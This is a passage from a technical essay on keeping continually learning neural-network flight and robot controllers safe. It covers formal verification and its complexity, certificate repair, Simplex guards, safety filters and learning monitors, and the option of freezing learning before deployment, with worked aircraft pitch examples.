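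Suppose learning now moves the weights to w₁ = 1.9 and w₂ = 0.5. The new version is safe, but the best lower bound from straight lines is −4.75, so the proof fails. The verifier can still prove safety by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For x ≥ 0, the second ReLU is off and 1.2x + u is exactly −0.7x. For x ≤ 0, the first ReLU is off and the value is 0.7x. Both values stay between −3.5 and 0, which completes the proof, but the small change in the weights has doubled the number of cases.

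In satisfiability solving, the engineer uses a solver to search for a counterexample, which here is an x between −5 and 5 with |1.2x + u(x)| > 4. If the solver shows that no such x exists, the property holds. If w₁ were 2.1, the solver could return x = 5, where 1.2x + u(x) is −4.5, and the engineer would have a concrete failure to study.

### Why some networks defeat every method

Each ReLU is either on or off, and once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the whole network is linear. Looking for a violation within one pattern is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, in a network of 100 ReLUs.

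Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. The reason is that a network can encode any puzzle made of true-or-false variables. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The expression

ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x)

reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so it rewards definite answers. A condition such as "p or q or not r" becomes

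1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

which, for inputs of 0 or 1, equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Add up all these terms. With n variables and m conditions, the output can reach n/2 + m exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether an output stays below a given value would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does.

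This result is about the hardest networks, and a trained controller may be much easier to verify. But a system that has to renew its proof on a schedule needs a limit on verification time that holds for every version, and the theorem makes it unlikely that anyone can find a good limit for networks in general.

Designers can help by training networks that are easy to verify. Harapanahalli and colleagues included the output of a bound-propagation program in the training objective and stopped training only when the proof succeeded. For a quadrotor model with ten state variables, they took under ten minutes, not counting compilation, to train a controller together with a proof of contraction, the property that any two trajectories converge exponentially while they stay in a given region. The way the condition was written could decide whether the proof succeeded. In a one-variable example, two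 algebraically equivalent versions of a quantity that had to stay at or below zero gave upper bounds of 1.5 and 0, so only the second led to a proof.

### From the network to the closed loop

If engineers have no envelope, they have to analyse the network and the plant together. Closed-loop reachability starts with a set of possible states, computes all the commands the network could give, and then computes a set containing every state the plant could reach by the next step. It repeats the calculation from each new set. If a new set falls inside the previous one, the result holds for all time.

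Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because the errors accumulate. With both weights at 1 and a starting deviation of at most 2, the true deviation after one step is at most 1.4, which is inside the starting set. Interval bounds give 5.4, which exceeds the limit of 5 and causes a false alarm at the first step.

A barrier certificate avoids the repetition. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues used simulated runs to propose a certificate for a path-following car, then checked it with a satisfiability solver. Each time the solver found a state that broke the certificate's conditions, they added a simulation from that state and tried again. The method handled networks of up to a thousand neurons, but the car model was simple, with two state variables, a constant speed and a straight path.

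### What the tools handle now

Two annual competitions measure progress. The first, VNN-COMP, tests properties of a network on its own. Eight teams entered in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in an extended one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Eleven teams entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The networks include large image classifiers, but a typical property covers only small changes to one image.

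The time limits are long for a control loop. All the properties in one benchmark share at most six hours, such as 3.6 minutes each for 100 properties or an hour each for six. Easy properties may take far less time. Most of the tools, including the winner, ran on a server with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor, and few aircraft or drones could carry such a server in addition to their other equipment.

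Ladner and colleagues also note that many verifiers' proofs assume exact real arithmetic, while the running program rounds its numbers. In 2026, the organisers had to create a separate category for counterexamples that violated a property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. A controller that barely passes its check could fail it because of rounding, so the designer should leave a margin.

The second competition, part of ARCH-COMP, covers closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks, the same 12 as in 2025. The controllers are small:

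| Benchmark | Controller | What the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Five layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds after the car in front slows down |
| Cart with a rotating weight | Three hidden layers, of 20 neurons each in two of its three controllers | 5 or 20 seconds |
| Unicycle model of a car | One layer of 500 neurons | Reaching a target within 10 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Nine networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons | Keeping two aircraft apart |

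The starting sets are narrow too. The unicycle starts in a square 0.05 units wide, about ten units from its target. A proof of this kind covers only one manoeuvre, so a controller that flies for hours needs an invariant set or a certificate.

### Reusing the last proof

Learning usually changes the weights only slightly, so most of an old proof may still apply. The simplest form of incremental verification uses the margin in the old result. With both weights at 1, the exact bound on |1.2x + u| is 1, which is 3 below the limit. Changing either weight by δ changes the command by at most 5δ, so every version with both weights within 0.6 of 1 is safe. Checking this takes two comparisons. Spending extra time on a tight proof saves time on later versions because it permits larger changes. If the verifier had stopped at its first successful bound of 2.5, the permitted change would be only 0.3.

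In a deep network, a change to an early layer passes through all the later weights, so the permitted change can be very small. If an update exceeds that limit, the verifier can still reuse the splits from the previous proof. After verifying the version with weights of 1.9 and 0.5, it can start the next proof with the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 instead of finding them again. Proof transfer stores a set of values at some middle layer from which the rest of the network always gives a safe output. If learning has changed only the layers before that point, the verifier only has to show that their outputs still fall within the stored set.

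Checking each new version is easier when only the controller's last layer changes in flight, as in Neural-Fly. Engineers could bound the outputs of the other layers before takeoff, region by region. For each new version, they would then only need to bound a weighted sum of those outputs.

### Repairing a certificate or a controller

If a verifier rejects a new version, the system keeps its old one. Repair methods instead try to restore the proof. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, address obstacles that appear after deployment and invalidate a neural barrier certificate. They draw a box around the new obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it.

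Inside the box, the method first tries to change only the certificate's last layer. The certificate's conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can search for weights that satisfy them at a finite grid of points. The program imposes slightly stricter conditions at each point so that, given limits on how fast the functions can vary, the original conditions also hold at the states in between. If this fails, the method adjusts the local controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both the certificate and the controller inside the box.

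Repair for the first obstacle took 68 and 50 seconds on two small benchmarks, 322 seconds on a hill-climbing car, and 932 seconds on a pendulum. Repairs for later obstacles were usually faster because they could start from the last repaired certificate, and the quickest took 11 seconds. Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times over retraining everything. That average covers only three cases, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5, because full retraining exceeded its two-hour limit in all the others. This is a strong result for repair, but the plant and the obstacles' positions were known, and no controller was learning continually.

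*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs the controller itself. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one command per cell. ReachECO runs a reachability analysis until some set of states leads to a violation, then looks for a safer command there. Often none exists. For example, a car closing on the one ahead may already be going too fast to stop. ReachECO then goes back one step and looks for a command that is safe for one step longer, and so on. Finally, a solver chooses one command per cell so that the choices together satisfy all these requirements.

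For cruise control, ReachECO took an average of 19 seconds to verify and repair the controller when given only collisions as unsafe states, and two seconds when also given every state from which a collision was unavoidable. In another test, a car's controller had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The repaired cells may have held rare faults, or the reachability bounds may have been too loose to prove them safe. After each patch, ReachECO resumes its analysis from the earliest affected step, reusing part of its previous proof. All this happens before deployment, on systems with few state variables.

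### Checking only the states ahead

A full proof covers states that the plant may never visit. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks a neural barrier certificate only in the region that the plant could reach soon. Its example is a satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. At each step, a program uses the known limits on thrust to compute a growing cone of possible future states. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the program finds the certificate's boundary between the satellite and that state. It then checks the certificate's conditions there, one pattern of active ReLUs at a time, moving to neighbouring patterns inside the cone.

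The local check was much faster than checking the whole certificate. The full check took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds with four layers. With eight layers of 16 neurons, it hadn't finished after two hours. The local check took less than 16 milliseconds a step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. For the eight-layer network, it found violations in 164 of 323 runs when it looked 20 seconds ahead, but in only five when it looked four seconds ahead.

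Henzinger and colleagues also prove a condition under which such a check is fast enough. Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time the system needs to react. If every check covers the next 2ε + h seconds and finishes within ε, the warning always comes in time. The guarantee holds only if every check meets the deadline, which an average check time of 16 milliseconds doesn't ensure. The researchers note that checking takes more work when the plant is close to the certificate's boundary, which is also when a late answer would matter most.

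The controller and the certificate never changed in these tests. The cone depends only on the thrust limits, so it would still contain the future states if learning changed the controller but kept thrust within those limits. But the certificate's conditions depend on the controller's commands, so they would need checking again.

### Choosing from a set of proved controllers

Engineers can finish all the proofs in advance for changes they can foresee. In *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021) switch a model racing car between three groups of controllers, for normal driving, cautious driving and stopping, without having to run any proofs while the car is moving. Each group has a policy that states when the car may use it. For example, if the laser scanner finds an object within 1.2 units, normal driving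 becomes unsuitable until six consecutive readings are clear.

This resembles gain scheduling with a proof attached to each entry, and like gain scheduling, it has no entry for damage that nobody listed. The guarantee also doesn't show that a new group can safely take over from the state in which the old one left the car. At each step, the manager releases a command that satisfies one group's policy, but it checks that command together with the group's own earlier outputs, including those from steps when another group was controlling the car.

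| Work | What changes during operation | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | The region the program checks | The controller and the certificate |
| Lv and colleagues | The obstacles, then the certificate near them and sometimes the local controller | The plant, and the controller and certificate elsewhere |
| Kresse and colleagues | Nothing, since repair comes before deployment | The repaired controller |
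| Pearce and colleagues | Which group of controllers is active | Each controller |

None of these systems has a controller that keeps learning from the plant. They supply useful parts for one, but staying safe after a new obstacle appears doesn't prove that a system would be safe under continual learning, where the controller may change again before the verifier has finished checking the previous version.

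### Twenty milliseconds per proof

If a controller updates its weights 50 times a second, each proof has to finish within 20 milliseconds. ReachECO's two-second run would span 100 updates, and the fastest certificate repair would span about 550. Only very fast checks, such as comparing the weights with a stored margin, fit comfortably within that limit.

The alternative is to check candidates in the background. The system copies the learner's current weights, keeps the old version in control while the verifier checks the copy, and swaps the copy in if it passes. If a proof takes T seconds, the new weights are T seconds old when they take effect and 2T seconds old by the time the next copy passes and replaces them. With m computers starting proofs at staggered times, the greatest age falls to T + T/m. For a ten-second proof, ten computers reduce this age from 20 seconds to 11, but no number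 of computers can bring it below ten. If a candidate is rejected, the weights in use get older still before they are replaced.

For slow changes, such as wear in a robot's joints, this delay does almost no harm, and version checking looks very attractive. After sudden damage, the same delay can be dangerous. In the pitch example, the aircraft with the broken tail has less than 2.5 seconds before it passes its ten-degree limit. Even if the learner found the right gain at once, a one-degree deviation would grow to 6.7 degrees during a two-second proof.

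Batching can also disrupt learning. A direct learning rule corrects the gain until the error disappears, which assumes that the corrected gain is in control. If the old gain of 0.4 stays active, the corrections don't affect the error, and the rule keeps raising the candidate gain. With the earlier adaptation gain of 0.5, the candidate rises from 0.4 to 2.68 in half a second, passing the correct value of 1.0 and the stability limit of 2.5. An indirect scheme avoids this because it estimates the plant from the commands the aircraft received, whichever version issued them. In this noise-free example, it finds the damaged coefficient of 1.5 in one step. A designer who wants to check versions in the background should therefore prefer indirect learning, or stop the rule while the verifier works.

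### The changeover

Proving each version safe does not make it safe to switch between them, because alternating between two stable versions can make the plant's state diverge. A supervisor can prevent this if the verifier supplies an invariant set with each version, instead of only a yes or no. The supervisor swaps in a new version only when the plant's current state lies inside that version's set. The plant then stays in that set until the next swap, when the supervisor applies the same test, so it remains safe through any number of changes.

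The two spiralling versions A₁ and A₂ show the test at work. With a limit of 5 on the distance from zero, they have the invariant sets

10x₁² + x₂² ≤ 25 and x₁² + 10x₂² ≤ 25

The runaway path began with a change from A₁ to A₂ at the state (0, −3.01). The second expression is about 91 there, so the supervisor would block the change until the spiral had shrunk. Lv and colleagues use a related condition when their plant crosses into or out of a repaired box. They bound the certificate's values just before and just after the crossing and require the two to be compatible.

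The supervisor doesn't need such a test if every version satisfies the same control envelope. This is the strongest case for checking every version, but it holds only if one envelope suits every plant that might occur.

Sudden damage undermines both remedies. The supervisor's test relies on the old version to keep the aircraft safe during the wait, but the old invariant set applied to the intact aircraft. The verifier also needs a model of the damaged aircraft. If it still used the original coefficient of 0.9, it would approve the gain of 0.4, which lets the damaged aircraft drift out of control. Until the system has estimated a new model and finished a new proof, something other than the latest approved version has to keep the aircraft within its limits.

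## The case for guarding an unproved learner

A simple verified controller could keep the aircraft safe while the verifier checks a new version of the learner. Some engineers would keep that controller permanently on standby and never verify the learner. If a monitor can stop any dangerous command and hand control to the verified controller, the quality of the learning affects only performance. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, which are both small programs, however large the network is and however often it changes.

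Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose putting a guard around the learned controller in machines that contain foundation models, the very large networks behind chatbots and some newer robots. They consider direct formal verification of such networks too hard to scale.

### How the Simplex architecture works

The best-known guard is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that it was first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade control software while it was running. A learning update is in effect an upgrade to running control software.

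Sha set out the reasoning in 2001. Foo's summary in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* is that splitting a budget between several versions of a program can raise or lower reliability, depending on how the versions fit together. A simple, reliable core that maintains the critical functions matters most. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

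In one common form, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learner reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the plant to calculate where that command could take it by the next step.
3. If all of those states are in the recoverable set, the monitor passes the command to the plant.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over and steers the plant away from the edge of the set.
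5. A second rule returns control to the learner once the plant is far enough inside.

Engineers have to prove that the fallback controller keeps the plant inside the recoverable set and that the monitor never lets the learner move the plant out of that set. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, therefore require the safety controller and the switching logic to be verified, but not the complex controller.

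### A proof that leaves out the learner

Suppose the plant is again x(next) = 1.2x + u, without gusts, and the elevator's effect u can't exceed 1 in size. The aircraft must stay within ten degrees.

A state can be within the limit and still be unrecoverable. At six degrees, full correction gives 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2, and the deviation keeps growing until it passes ten degrees at the ninth step. Any deviation above five degrees also keeps growing, because the plant adds more at each step than the elevator can remove.

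Every deviation up to 5 is recoverable. The fallback controller applies u = −1.2x if the elevator can deliver it, and full correction otherwise. In the first case, the next deviation is zero. In the second, its size is 1.2|x| − 1, which is at most 6 − 1 = 5. The recoverable set is therefore exactly the range from −5 to 5.

The monitor accepts the learner's command only if

|1.2x + u| ≤ 5

If the deviation is within five degrees now, it will also be within five degrees at the next step. The test ensures this if the monitor accepts the command, and the fallback controller ensures it if the monitor rejects the command. The same argument applies at every later step, so an aircraft that starts within five degrees always stays within five degrees.

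The proof does not depend on how the learner chose u, so it still holds if the learning rule has the wrong sign, the network's weights are corrupted, or u comes from a random-number generator. As with a control envelope, it needs no separate argument about switching between versions.

Gusts make the recoverable set smaller. If a gust can change the deviation by up to g, with g below 1, the fallback controller has only 1 − g left for correcting the deviation, so it can recover only from deviations of at most 5(1 − g). For g = 0.2 the limit is 4, and the monitor has to reject any command for which |1.2x + u| exceeds 3.8.

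### When to switch

A simpler monitor ignores the proposed command and switches when the deviation passes a threshold. It has to allow for the worst commands the learner could give before the next check:

| Steps between checks | Largest deviation at which the learner may keep control |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | None |

If the monitor checked only every fourth step, four bad commands would take the aircraft from zero to 5.37, so the learner could never have control. Slow monitoring can thus remove the benefit of learning even if the recoverable set is large.

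Recovery also takes time. From a deviation of 4, the fallback controller reaches zero in nine steps. From 4.9 it takes 22 steps, and from 5 it can only hold the deviation where it is. A designer who needs a quick recovery therefore has to switch to the fallback earlier. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing designs of backup controllers for ignoring real-time deadlines.

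### Guards that correct single commands

Simplex replaces a dangerous command with the fallback controller's command. A safety filter changes the learner's command as little as possible. At a deviation of 4, commands up to 0.2 are acceptable. If the learner proposes 0.7, a Simplex guard applies −1 and the deviation falls to 3.8. A filter applies 0.2 and the deviation rises to 5, where only full correction is acceptable.

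A shield does a similar job on a finite model of the plant. Engineers divide the states into cells and compute in advance which actions are safe in each. This suits problems with few states, but the cells make the shield stricter than necessary. If one cell contains every deviation from 4 to 5, the shield must reject every action except full correction there, although 0.2 is safe at 4. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields from safety filters on this basis, because filters work directly on the original states, which are often continuous.

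Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the aircraft, h = 5 − |x| is the remaining margin. The filter requires

h(x(next)) ≥ (1 − c)·h(x), with c between 0 and 1

so that one step can use up at most a fraction c of the margin. The margin then never becomes negative. With c = 0.5 and a deviation of 4, the next deviation may be at most 4.5, so u must be −0.3 or lower. Setting c = 1 gives back the monitor's earlier rule, while a smaller c makes the filter intervene sooner and more gently.

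In continuous time, the condition becomes

∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

for some α > 0. A barrier certificate, as in the earlier proofs, is about a loop whose controller is already in place. Here u is still free, so the inequality sorts acceptable commands from unacceptable ones, whichever controller proposes them. The filter then looks for the acceptable command closest to the learner's. If the plant's equations are linear in u, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve very quickly when it is small.

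The inequality can require more than the motors can deliver, as *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) warns. If a designer chose h = 8 − |x| for the aircraft and forgot the limit on the elevator, the filter would still find acceptable commands at a deviation of 7, when the aircraft was already beyond recovery, and would find none above 7.5.

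Another complication is that a drone's command changes its acceleration, while its distance from an obstacle depends on its position. A drone one metre from a wall is safe if it is hovering but probably not if it is approaching at ten metres per second. The command first appears in the second derivative of h, so the filter needs a higher-order condition that accounts for speed as well as distance.

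Engineers can also avoid computing the recoverable set in advance. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) distinguishes explicit monitors, which use a predefined set, from implicit ones, which simulate the backup controller from the current situation. For the aircraft, an implicit monitor would calculate 1.2x + u, use the model to simulate the backup controller from that point, and accept the command if the simulated deviation came back down. This saves work at design time but requires more computation at every step.

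Oh and colleagues prove the general form of the aircraft result for reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The filtered plant always stays inside the safe set, whatever sequence of policies the learning algorithm produces. The theorem holds if the plant starts in the set, a perfect filter exists and the plant's behaviour doesn't change over time. Sudden damage violates the last condition, so Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add an uncertainty monitor and a robust fallback controller to Simplex, and *LBA-CBF* (2026) updates the filter's plant model in flight.

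### Moving part of certification to run time

A guard checks every command during the flight, but certifiers traditionally want all their evidence beforehand. Rushby argued in 2008 that they should accept some of it later. He wrote that accidents seldom happen in the conditions designers anticipated, because traditional methods already work so well. Attention has therefore turned to events such as major structural damage. Software for those events has to adapt, so it doesn't yet have its final form when the certifier examines it.

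Rushby proposes basing certification on an assurance case, which states the safety claims, the evidence for them and the argument connecting the two. A standard such as DO-178B mostly prescribes processes and evidence, and leaves the claims and the argument implicit. Once the claims are explicit, engineers can build monitors that supply evidence for some of them while the system runs. Rushby doesn't want this to replace the work done before deployment. For a guarded learner, the certifier would examine the proofs about the fallback controller and the monitor before the first flight, and the monitor would check the learner's commands during flight.

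He advises against monitoring low-level software requirements, because critical software nearly always meets them. The monitored properties should come from the safety analysis of the whole aircraft. For the A340 that ran two of its tanks dry, he suggests monitoring the minimum level in the tanks that feed the engines.

As with convergence, a monitor can enforce a requirement that something good eventually happens only if the requirement has a deadline. Rushby's example is "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour". The guarded aircraft also needs a deadline, because a useless learner could hold the deviation at 4 forever without breaking the limit of 5.

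Suppose the requirement is that the deviation fall below 1 within 20 steps. A monitor that checks at step 20 can detect a failure but can't prevent it. To enforce the deadline, the monitor has to switch to the fallback controller early enough for it to bring the deviation below 1 in time. At a deviation of 4 the fallback controller needs eight steps, so the switch has to come by step 12. For an initial deviation of 4.9, even an immediate switch is too late, so a guard that enforces the deadline works for a smaller set of initial deviations than one that enforces only the limit.

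Automatic interventions can also cause harm. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a major upset when the display system registered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. The rate was real, but the programmers had classed such rates as implausible, so the software reset the data bus and the displays went blank. A false alarm in a Simplex system should be less dangerous, because it hands control to a verified fallback controller. However, the proof for that controller applies only if the plant is inside the recoverable set when it takes over.

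Rushby also points out that choosing a response often takes less diagnosis than engineers expect. For a jet engine, the only possible actions are to do nothing, reduce power, shut it down or discharge the fire extinguisher. A Simplex monitor chooses between two controllers, so it doesn't have to determine why the learner's command is dangerous.

### Monitors that watch the learner

For an aircraft with many state variables and unknown damage, engineers may have no recoverable set to monitor. In the early 2000s, teams at NASA and West Virginia University tried measuring the learning itself instead, while working on the Intelligent Flight Control System, NASA's project to fly neural networks on a modified F-15.

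NASA's confidence tool, which Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describe, calculates an error bar around the network's output during operation. The method is Bayesian, which means that it treats the weights as uncertain and updates a probability distribution over them as data arrive. For a network with the output Wᵀφ(x), the variance that comes from the weights is

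φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. The variance is large when the present input differs from those the network has learned from, and it normally shrinks as similar data accumulate.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested the tool on an F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. During the run, one of the canards, the small control surfaces in front of the wings, failed, and the pilot moved the stick back and forth. The interval was narrow before the failure and much wider just after it, then narrowed again as the pilot gave further commands and the network adapted.

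A narrow interval doesn't measure how much the network helps. In separate simulations, Gupta and colleagues changed the canards' gain to values between −0.5 and 2. The network noticeably reduced the disturbance from the failure when the gain was negative but made almost no difference when it was positive.

The West Virginia group put monitors at several points around the network. Liu and colleagues placed a novelty detector at the input to stop abnormal data from reaching the learner. It applies a mathematical transformation to data from normal flight, then finds the smallest sphere that contains the transformed data. The transformation lets the boundary follow curved shapes in the original data. A point far enough outside the sphere counts as novel. This detector reacted to the stuck stabilator and the damaged aileron in the F-15 simulator.

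To monitor the learning itself, Liu and colleagues built a second set of monitors, four "Lyapunov-like" functions that compare distances inside the network with distances in the data it is meant to represent. All four stayed near zero before the stabilator failed, spiked at the failure and returned towards zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer to settle after the aileron damage. The damaged aircraft in the pitch example would pass its ten-degree limit in about 2.5 seconds too, so waiting for such a function to settle could leave too little time for a fallback controller.

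Liu added a validity index at the output, a score for how far to trust each prediction. It picked out poor fits in regions with little data or too little learning. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* explains that the right monitor depends on how the network learns. The Lyapunov-like functions suit a network that trains on each new data point, because they react to rapid changes. They work badly for a network that learns from a buffer of stored points, where the validity index is better. The paper concludes that no single aspect of an adaptive system is likely to show reliably that it is working correctly.

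These scores are weaker evidence than an invariant set, which covers every later state if the assumptions about the plant and the disturbances hold. A confidence interval describes only one output at one moment. Even a perfectly calibrated 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20, or about once a second at 20 outputs a second.

The interval also depends on its statistical model. If the functions φ can't represent the damage, more data can shrink the interval around a wrong answer. Even if the output is accurate, a lag in the elevator could make the aircraft oscillate. The Lyapunov-like functions fell during these tests, but nobody had proved that they must keep falling, which is the property that makes a true Lyapunov function useful.

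The scores still have a practical advantage because they can react to damage that no one listed and the plant model omits. A poor score is a good reason to switch early, but it doesn't show that the fallback controller can recover the aircraft.

### Trials on robots and aircraft

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) put a Simplex guard around a path-following controller trained by reinforcement learning. The guarded controllers met the goal of keeping a wheeled robot within 0.9 metres of its path. On one path the monitor never switched controllers, and the mean speed of 0.543 metres per second almost matched that of the unguarded learner. On a square path the monitor did switch, and the robot stayed within the limit.

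The guard also had a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, which kept the fallback controller in charge long after a switch. At the learner's speed, the robot would have covered nearly seven metres in that time. The dwell time was long partly because the certified region was small. The final test ran the guarded controller on a real Clearpath Husky robot.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, aim to enlarge that region. They use contraction to certify a target set, then use reachability analysis to find further states from which the fallback controller reaches it. They tested the method on the design equations, then in a detailed simulator with unmodelled dynamics, and finally on a physical robot. The guard maintained safety when they injected faults and when the main controller was a network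 trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The fault tests are better evidence for the guard than a run in which the learner behaves well, because the faults forced the guard to act.

A drone trial shows that filters can run fast enough on board. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three flights along a 5.5-metre line through a space with nine cylindrical obstacles. The filter ran 250 times a second on the drone's own computer and pushed the drone sideways around obstacles. Its barrier condition is fourth-order because the motors' torques appear only in the fourth derivative of position. However, the main controller was a conventional predictive one, the researchers knew where the obstacles were, and cameras in the room tracked the drone. Three flights are too few to say much about reliability.

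For full-sized aircraft, the guard has usually been a person. The US Air Force flies learned agents on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Edwards Air Force Base says that machine learning had long been off limits in flight because of the high risk and the lack of independent control, and that the X-62A carries safety pilots who can disengage the agent. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that test pilots still fly with the software for the same reason. The flights Edwards describes are favorable evidence about the learned agents, but they provide little evidence about the guard because the safety pilots never had to intervene. A safety pilot also has to judge when to step in without a computed recoverable set.

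### When the guard intervenes too often

A guard that keeps overriding the learner can cancel the benefit of having a learner. Suppose the aircraft's learner always commands u = +1. The Simplex monitor accepts the first three commands, which take the deviation to 3.64, and then starts rejecting later ones. Soon the learner controls at most one step in nine, and the deviation swings between about 3 and 5. With a minimal filter, the deviation climbs to 5 and stays there while the filter overrides every command. The aircraft is safe in both cases, but the fallback controller alone would have brought the deviation to zero.

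This learner is deliberately bad, but a competent one can have similar problems if it doesn't account for the guard. Oh and colleagues cite control studies in which such a policy kept attempting unsafe actions and the repeated overrides made the system oscillate, an effect called chattering. Jäger and colleagues see chattering as the main drawback of safety filters. They see a different weakness in Simplex, where a loosely certified region makes the monitor switch unnecessarily.

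Oh and colleagues prove that a learner trained with a perfect filter can eventually do as well as the best safy policy, provided its algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem of the same kind. The learner can treat the filter as part of its environment. A filter is perfect if it passes every command that keeps the plant inside the largest possible safe set and replaces every other command with one that does. The rule |1.2x + u| ≤ 5 gives such a filter for the aircraft. In their experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, filtered learners committed no violations during training and eventually matched or beat unfiltered ones.

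The theorem concerns long-run performance, but a damaged aircraft may have only seconds. The theorem also requires the largest safe set, which is easy to find for one state variable but usually impossible to compute exactly for a realistic aircraft. Engineers can use a smaller set and keep the safety guarantee, though they may lose some performance. If they approximate the largest set with a neural network instead, they lose the guarantee unless they verify the approximation.

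Interventions can become rarer as the learner improves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a learner to plan the path of a drifting car. With the filter, training converged faster and average rewards were higher. The filter corrected the learner heavily in early runs and less in later ones. But in the early runs, large sideways errors built up despite the corrections and ended the run, so the filter did not fully compensate for a poor learner.

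### Learning from altered commands

A guard also changes the data that the learner receives. Suppose the aircraft's learner estimates the plant's coefficient from each step. At a deviation of 4 it proposes 0.7, the Simplex monitor rejects this, and the fallback controller applies −1. The next deviation is 3.8. If the learner assumes that its own command took effect, it calculates

(3.8 − 0.7)/4 = 0.775

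A coefficient below 1 means the aircraft's deviations die away on their own. The true value is 1.2, and the learner would calculate it exactly if the guard reported the command it had applied: (3.8 + 1)/4 = 1.2.

A learner that estimates a plant model needs the command that was applied, but some other learners need the command they proposed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that on-policy algorithms, a class of reinforcement learning methods that improve a policy using data from that same policy, have to store the proposed command. Such an algorithm adjusts the probability of the choices the policy made, and the policy didn't choose the filter's command. The applied command still determines what happens next, so the learner in effect trains on a plant with a filter built in. Storing the wrong command doesn't make the guarded aircraft unsafe, but it may disrupt the learning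 and make the filter intervene more often.

A learner that trains behind a filter may also come to depend on it, since it has no reason to avoid commands that the filter corrects without penalty. *Safety Filtering While Training* considers this harmless if the filter stays on after training. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tries to build the filter's safety behaviour into the policy so that drones can fly without the filter. Across 18 flights, no propeller came within three centimetres of an obstacle's rim. But when the drones had to pass through a tight opening, the policy steered two of them towards each other until they touched. The researchers traced the contact to the policy's commands rather than to poor tracking, so this was the kind of error that a filter running in flight is meant to catch.

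## The case for ending learning before deployment

Engineers can avoid most of these problems by ending the learning before the aircraft enters service. The controller can still contain a neural network trained on flight data, but its weights stay fixed in the air. If later flights reveal a weakness, engineers retrain the network on the ground, verify the new version and release it to the fleet. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, calls such a system "learned AI" and one that keeps changing in operation "learning AI".

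### One version to approve

Freezing the controller leaves time to verify it. Six hours is a short time to spend on a proof for a version that will fly for a year. The results stay valid as long as that version is in service and the plant matches its model.

Flying hours also accumulate as evidence about a fixed controller. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with the same version (these figures are invented), the fleet would gather three million hours of evidence annually. That is still far short of what aviation's reliability target would require, and the count restarts with each release. With monthly releases, each version would collect only 250,000 hours.

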